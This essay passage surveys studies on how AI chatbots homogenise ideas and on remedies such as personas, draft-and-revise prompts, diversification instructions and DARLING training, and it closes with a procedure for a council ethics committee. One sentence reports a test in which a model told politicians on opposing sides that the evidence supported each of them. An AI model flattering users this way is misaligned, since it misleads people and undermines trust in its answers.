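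$$d(y) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\alpha_i(y) - \bar\alpha_i\right)^2}.$$

Rios-Sialer tried this on about 200 very short love stories about a nurse that Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote from the same prompt. The features were the nurse's gender and whether the couple was of different sexes or the same sex. The average scores were 0.99 for a different-sex couple and 0 for a same-sex couple. A reader interested in the plots might have found the stories reasonably varied, but a reader in a same-sex relationship could have read all of them without finding a couple like their own.

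The choice of features could change a council's conclusions just as much. Suppose the councillors score a chatbot's proposals on whether they provide a bed tonight and whether they fit the budget, and both averages are 0.9. The caravan park scores 1 on each, so its distance from the typical proposal is only 0.1. The camp's residents might ask instead whether they can bring a dog (average 0) and lock the door (average 0.1). The caravan park scores 1 on these features too, but its distance is now 0.95. The councillors would conclude that the missing proposal was an ordinary one, while the residents would see that it was the most unusual.

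Rios-Sialer does not want to protect every difference. Developers should want every answer to score zero for toxicity, for example, and some homogenisation of this kind is part of making a model safe. For the same reason, a council needn't worry if no model ever suggests turning off the tap.

The method depends on someone naming the right features. If nobody asks the people in the camp, "admits dogs" may never be named as a feature, and a list of eight shelters that all turn dogs away could still count as varied.

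## What restores variety, and what does it cost?

A remedy for homogenisation has to fit its cause. If ten councils get similar lists because they type the same question into the same model, giving each council a different starting point could help. If each list is repetitive because every idea continues from the last, users need to steer the model away from its own earlier text. If councillors adopt a suggestion before they have thought of anything themselves, when they open the chat may matter more than what they type. If the cause is post-training, only developers can change it.

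### Different starting points

Deng and colleagues tried to restore variety by giving each of 99 GPT-4o sessions its own persona. The "ordinary" personas were drawn at random from a public collection of 200,000 invented people, and included a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding. The "creative" personas were fitness entrepreneurs, such as the founders of Peloton and Lululemon. As in the main comparison, each session produced ten ideas for fitness products.

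The researchers also tested a draft-and-revise prompt, a form of chain-of-thought prompting, which makes a model work in steps. The model wrote ten short titles, revised them to be bolder and more distinct, and then turned them into full ideas.

| Source of about 990 ideas | Combinations of activity, need and product type | New categories per idea within a list | Diversity by embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
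| People | 208 | 1.02 | 11.6 |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 89 | 1.02 | 6.9 |
| Creative personas | 164 | 0.99 | 7.6 |
| Ordinary personas | 208 | 0.88 | 8.5 |
| Draft and revise | 162 | 1.35 | 9.3 |
| Ordinary personas, draft and revise | 264 | 1.07 | 10.1 |

With ordinary personas, GPT-4o covered as many combinations as people did. Entrepreneur personas helped less, perhaps because people often write about these entrepreneurs together, so their names lead the model to similar ideas. But ordinary personas also increased fixation. The persona's description stays in the text the model is continuing, and each list became more repetitive. Drafting and revising more than made up for this, although part of the gain probably came from writing all ten ideas at once, since revising added less when the model wrote them one at a time. People who followed similar instructions did not produce more varied ideas.

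Personas also helped newer models. The first ideas of ten GPT-5.6 Sol sessions covered 13.1 categories with ordinary personas and 4.2 without them, compared with 14.3 for people. Although the personas covered as many combinations as people did, their 208 combinations could leave out many that people thought of.

*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* compares more ways of changing the request, using products for students. Diversity is again one minus the average similarity.

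| How the ideas were produced | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Students without AI | 0.773 |
| GPT-4o with random personas | 0.757 |
| GPT-4o solving problems that students had identified | 0.739 |
| GPT-4o with random design constraints | 0.735 |
| GPT-4o, draft and revise | 0.698 |
| GPT-4o with a random Shakespeare sonnet in the prompt | 0.686 |
| GPT-4o, ordinary request | 0.679 |
| "Bold ideas" agent | 0.575 |
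| GPT-4o, one idea per fresh session | 0.452 |

One persona was a nursing student who works night shifts, and one constraint was that the product must fold flat to fit in an envelope. Both give the model something to design around, unlike a sonnet. For the student-identified problems, GPT-4o read a student's idea and proposed different solutions to the problem it addressed. A council could similarly ask a model for solutions to its residents' complaints, and the variety would then come from the residents.

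The result for fresh sessions suggests that the ten towns could end up with similar ideas. When the model writes a long list, its earlier suggestions are in its context, so it can avoid repeating them. A hundred separate chats have no shared context, and many of them produce the same first idea.

Pooling ideas from four companies' models gave a diversity score of 0.763, which was not reliably different from the students' score. But the best of the four models scored 0.756 by itself, so pooling mainly protects a user who doesn't know which model is best. For essays on public questions, deliberately diverse sets from five models still missed about a quarter of the human arguments.

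A user could also ask for far more ideas. When the pool of GPT-4o ideas grew from 100 to 1,000, the average distance from a student's idea to the closest AI idea fell from 0.546 to 0.478. For the student idea hardest to match, the distance fell only from 0.762 to 0.711. Generating the extra ideas costs almost nothing, but reading 1,000 ideas at 20 seconds each takes more than five and a half hours.

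### Bold ideas can still be alike

The "bold ideas" agent took 100 product ideas and made each one bolder, twice. The researchers expected this to increase variety, but many of the ideas ended up involving scents, apparently because the model tends to make ideas bolder in the same way. Eccentric personas, such as Martians, moved the ideas further from the students' ideas, but the new ideas also clustered.

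This distinction between unusual and varied ideas also helps to explain the results of *IDEAFix* (Carichon, Sharma and colleagues, 2026). *IDEAFix* tested 25 prompts with five models on 81 design tasks, including ethical dilemmas and goals such as promoting diversity at a university. Prompts based on established creativity methods produced more novel ideas than plain requests did, and short instructions to be wild or unconventional often worked better than elaborate methods. However, adding a surprising adjective to the task made ideas more novel but less diverse. Different models' answers also stayed similar and leaned strongly towards digital technology, so councils that all ask for wild ideas about homelessness might get similar apps.

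Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026), in *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*, had more success with instructions that refer to the other answers. They asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for stories, slogans and unusual uses for objects, in pools of 150. Telling the model to make its answer stand out from others it might give to the same task raised the average distance between answers by 0.04 to 0.06 and used only about 10% more tokens.

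A stronger version first asked the model to name five broad directions, then divided the 150 answers equally among them. Combined with the instruction to stand out, this raised the average distance by 0.13 to 0.25. For GPT-5.4, it used 1.6 times as many tokens as a plain request. Showing the model some of its earlier answers and asking for something different worked about as well, but used up to 3.7 times as many tokens. Automatic quality scores did not fall with either version, though no human raters assessed the answers.

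A council could easily use the five directions, for example by asking for options under prevention, housing, income, health and policing. But if the next council has the same model choose its directions, it may get the same five. Each council's list would then be broader, but the two lists would still be similar. Directions from councillors or residents are more likely to differ between towns.

### Why did personas fail with metaphors?

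In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) reported much less encouraging results for personas. They asked 644 people for metaphors about four experiences, such as sitting through a boring class or living in a messy room. They then simulated each writer with a persona based on that person's age, gender, education, income, politics and other details. Every simulated pool was less varied than every human pool, including the one from people who had received AI ideas.

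The researchers tried to make the models' answers more varied by having simulated non-native speakers write in their own languages and then translate. The best model's answers still had an average similarity of 0.528, compared with 0.457 for the least varied human pool. Raising the temperature helped, but GPT-4o mini became more varied than the other simulations only at the highest setting, where about one word in seven was gibberish.

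The difference in tasks probably explains part of the conflict with the product studies. A nurse who works nights has particular needs that a product can meet. Knowing someone's income and politics helps a model much less in choosing an image for a boring class. Homelessness policy is closer to the product task, because a person with a dog or a night job needs particular things from a place to sleep.

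The results also depend on how variety is measured. Dong and Yakura used embeddings to compare each metaphor with the average of the others. When Deng and colleagues applied a similar measure to their fitness products, ordinary personas closed about a third of the gap between GPT-4o and people, but they closed all of it when the researchers counted combinations. The use of embeddings can't fully explain the smaller figure, because personas closed about 80% of the gap in the study of student products, which also used embeddings.

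The studies also used different models. Both product studies used GPT-4o for their main tests of personas, while the metaphor study used GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen 3.5. GPT-4o mini's metaphors were by far the most alike. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to run both tasks with the same personas and models and score the answers in the same ways.

Even for products, personas don't always add variety. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* also reanalyses GPT-4's ideas from a contest about businesses that reuse materials. Random personas made those ideas more alike in all four comparisons, raising the average similarity from 0.465 to 0.56 in one of them. A council that uses personas should therefore check that the lists differ.

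### Asking for ideas or for help with one's own

The part of the metaphor experiment with human writers tested when to bring in a model. One group had no AI. A second saw five metaphors from GPT-4o, with explanations, before writing their own. A third wrote a metaphor first and then saw five possible explanations for it.

Among native English speakers, the average similarity of the metaphors was 0.421 without AI and 0.457 with AI ideas. When the AI helped only with explanations, it was 0.426, not reliably different from the average without AI. Without AI, non-native speakers' metaphors were more varied than native speakers', with an average similarity of 0.398. This difference almost disappeared with AI ideas (0.451) but remained when the AI only helped to explain (0.409).

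Dong and Yakura describe this help as refinement and conclude that people should supply the ideas. The evidence supports this for the metaphors themselves. But when the researchers compared each metaphor together with its explanation, answers in both AI groups were more alike than those written without AI. They interpret this as convergence in style. Explanations also have content, though, and in policy that content may be what people disagree about. A council that writes its own proposals but has a model justify them could end up giving the same reasons as neighbouring councils.

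AI ideas also create an incentive problem like the one Doshi and Hauser described. Readers rated the metaphors and explanations on 100-point scales. Seeing AI ideas raised writers' scores for fit and clarity by 3.1 points among native speakers and 3.7 among non-native speakers. When AI helped only with explanations, native speakers gained about as much, but non-native speakers had no reliable gain. An official whose manager judges each paper separately may therefore have a reason to ask AI for ideas, even if the department would prefer more varied papers.

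Working in their own language might help non-native English speakers keep their answers varied. In the two AI groups, 84 of 228 non-native speakers chose to do this, and the AI translated their answers into English. Their metaphors had an average similarity of 0.421, compared with 0.427 for those who worked in English. This difference is tiny, and people who chose their own language may have differed in other ways. Still, a council that consults residents loses little by letting them write in the language they prefer, and some will find it easier to take part.

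### Two assistants with different jobs

In Kumar and colleagues' essay experiment, one group had either Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2 as a general assistant, and another had both models, each with a different role. For argumentative essays, one model raised counterarguments and the other commented on logic and evidence.

The average similarity between ideas was 0.735 without AI, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two. The increase with one assistant was statistically significant, but the difference between one and two assistants fell just short of significance (p = 0.065). The experiment therefore suggests, but doesn't establish, that two specialised assistants preserve variety. It also can't show whether the second model or the division of jobs was responsible, because it never tested one without the other.

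One assistant improved the essays by 0.33 points on a five-point scale and two improved them by 0.23, a difference that could be due to chance. Having two assistants more clearly strained people's attention. Those who had two were the most likely to feel overwhelmed or confused, and one person said the suggestions made them less sure of their direction. Participants had only about five minutes per essay, so a policy team with a week might cope better.

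### Training models to give varied answers

Prompts leave the model itself unchanged. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, changed the reward in post-training instead. Their method, DARLING, has a model write several answers to each request. A classifier trained on human judgments decides which answers mean the same thing. If $q_i$ is the quality of answer $i$, as scored by a reward model, and $d_{ij}$ is 1 when answers $i$ and $j$ differ in meaning and 0 when they don't, the reward is

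$$R_i = q_i \times \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} d_{ij}.$$

The second factor is the share of the other answers that differ from this one. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely. Suppose a model gives four answers about homelessness, two of which propose night shelters.

| Invented example | Quality | Share of others that differ | Combined reward | Above or below average, quality only | Above or below average, combined |
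|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night shelter | 0.9 | 2/3 | 0.6 | +0.175 | +0.025 |
| Night shelter, reworded | 0.9 | 2/3 | 0.6 | +0.175 | +0.025 |
| Rent subsidy | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | −0.025 | +0.125 |
| Office conversion | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | −0.325 | −0.175 |

Ordinary reward training makes the rent subsidy less likely, whereas DARLING increases its probability more than that of any other option. The office conversion still becomes less likely under DARLING, which multiplies the quality and diversity scores, so a poor answer can't score well just by being different.

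Li and colleagues trained two Llama models on 10,000 requests from real chatbot users. On a test of variety, the smaller model gave 5.3 distinct answers on average before training, 2.1 after ordinary reward training and 5.5 after DARLING. For the larger model, the figures were 3.0, 2.3 and 4.3. When asked four times where to shop for a leather wallet, the larger model originally answered "Amazon" all four times. After DARLING, it named three different shops in four answers.

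DARLING did not visibly reduce quality. In one standard comparison with GPT-4o as judge, the smaller model won 55% of the time after DARLING and 49% after ordinary reward training. Exploring more varied answers during training seems to have helped the model find better ones. This weakens the idea that developers must accept less variety to get better answers.

For value-laden decisions, however, the quality score may be the problem. In the invented example, office conversions might score 0.4 because most raters dislike them, and DARLING would still make them less likely even though a minority strongly prefers them. The classifier would also have to count a compulsory shelter and a voluntary one as different answers, even if their descriptions were almost identical.

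*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) addresses an earlier stage, the collection of preferences. A reward model can't learn that some people prefer a religious answer to a question about grief if every answer they can choose from is secular. The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that people within each country differed widely in the values they preferred in a chatbot's answers. The English answers of 21 models leaned almost entirely towards secular values and self-expression, and matched only 41% of people's preferences.

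The remedy was to use a simple prompt to get four answers representing diverse values from one model in a single reply. This raised the share of four-answer sets that included an answer reflecting traditional values from 15% to 60%, and the share that included one emphasising economic and physical security from 30% to 53%. Models learned people's different values much better from preferences between these deliberately varied answers than from preferences between ordinary answers, even when the ordinary answers came from 21 models.

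The researchers used this approach to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The dataset records disagreement, but developers must still decide how to use it. If they average the preferences, the model may go back to favouring the majority's answer. If they tailor answers to each user's values, answers will vary between users, but each user may see fewer options that people with other values would choose.

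### A procedure for a committee or policy team

A council can't retrain a model but can change how it uses one. None of these studies tested a complete procedure for a committee, but together they suggest one. Suppose a seven-member ethics committee has to advise on the homeless camp beside the school. The times in the table are rough guesses.

| Step | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Private lists | Each member writes down options and the people they affect, without AI or discussion | 30 minutes |
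| Separate queries | A clerk opens a new chat for each of about six value positions and asks for a few options | 1 hour |
| Merged list | The clerk combines duplicates and records the source of each option | 1–2 hours |
| Missing stakeholders | The committee looks for affected people with no acceptable option and asks them for suggestions | Days or weeks |
| Evaluation | Members rate the options privately, then discuss them | One or two meetings |

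Starting with private lists has the best experimental support. In the metaphor study, people who wrote their own metaphors first kept most of their variety, and Dong and Yakura cite earlier work in which people who thought independently before bringing in a model preserved more original ideas. The Seagate executives' objectives show how much a group can gain from separate lists. It is an inference that committees will gain as much when they discuss ethics.

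Experiments partly support using separate queries. Asking for diverse values increased variety within a single reply, and personas increased it across separate sessions, but combining the two for policy is untested. One chat could start from the view that nobody should use force against people who have done no harm, and another from the aim of housing as many people as possible. Others could describe a parent at the school or a camp resident with a dog. The clerk should include local facts, ask for short titles first and have the model revise any that overlap. Several short lists are probably better than one long one, because using a persona makes the options within each list more repetitive. Asking for options is also safer than asking for a verdict, since in AlgorithmWatch's test politicians on both sides received replies from a model saying that the evidence supported them.

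The advice to record each option's source is also an inference. A record would let the committee check whether a shortlist has dropped the members' and residents' proposals, which Choi and colleagues' results suggest is a particular risk if a model does the shortlisting. The clerk should hide the sources until members have rated the options once, in case the labels influence them. A common format would make the options easier to compare, but the original wording should stay available because a rewrite can remove a reason that one member cares about. In the study of student products, purchase intent barely changed when AI rewrote the students' ideas, so polish may matter less than one would expect.

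A model can help find missing stakeholders by naming groups that the camp affects, although Bond and colleagues tested prompts with categories on individuals, not committees. Its answer in the voice of a dog owner is only a guess about what dog owners want, so someone has to ask them. Asking them is the slowest step and the easiest to skip, but also the most likely to turn up something like the caravan park's offer.

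The evaluation will probably include more weak options than a single chatbot list would. In the study of student products, the further a student's idea was from the nearest AI idea, the lower its purchase intent. Weak options take time to read and discuss, but they won't necessarily make the final decision worse, because the committee can reject them. It should look at each group's ratings first, because the caravan park might average 4 out of 10 and still be the only option the dog owners would accept. That advice is again an inference.
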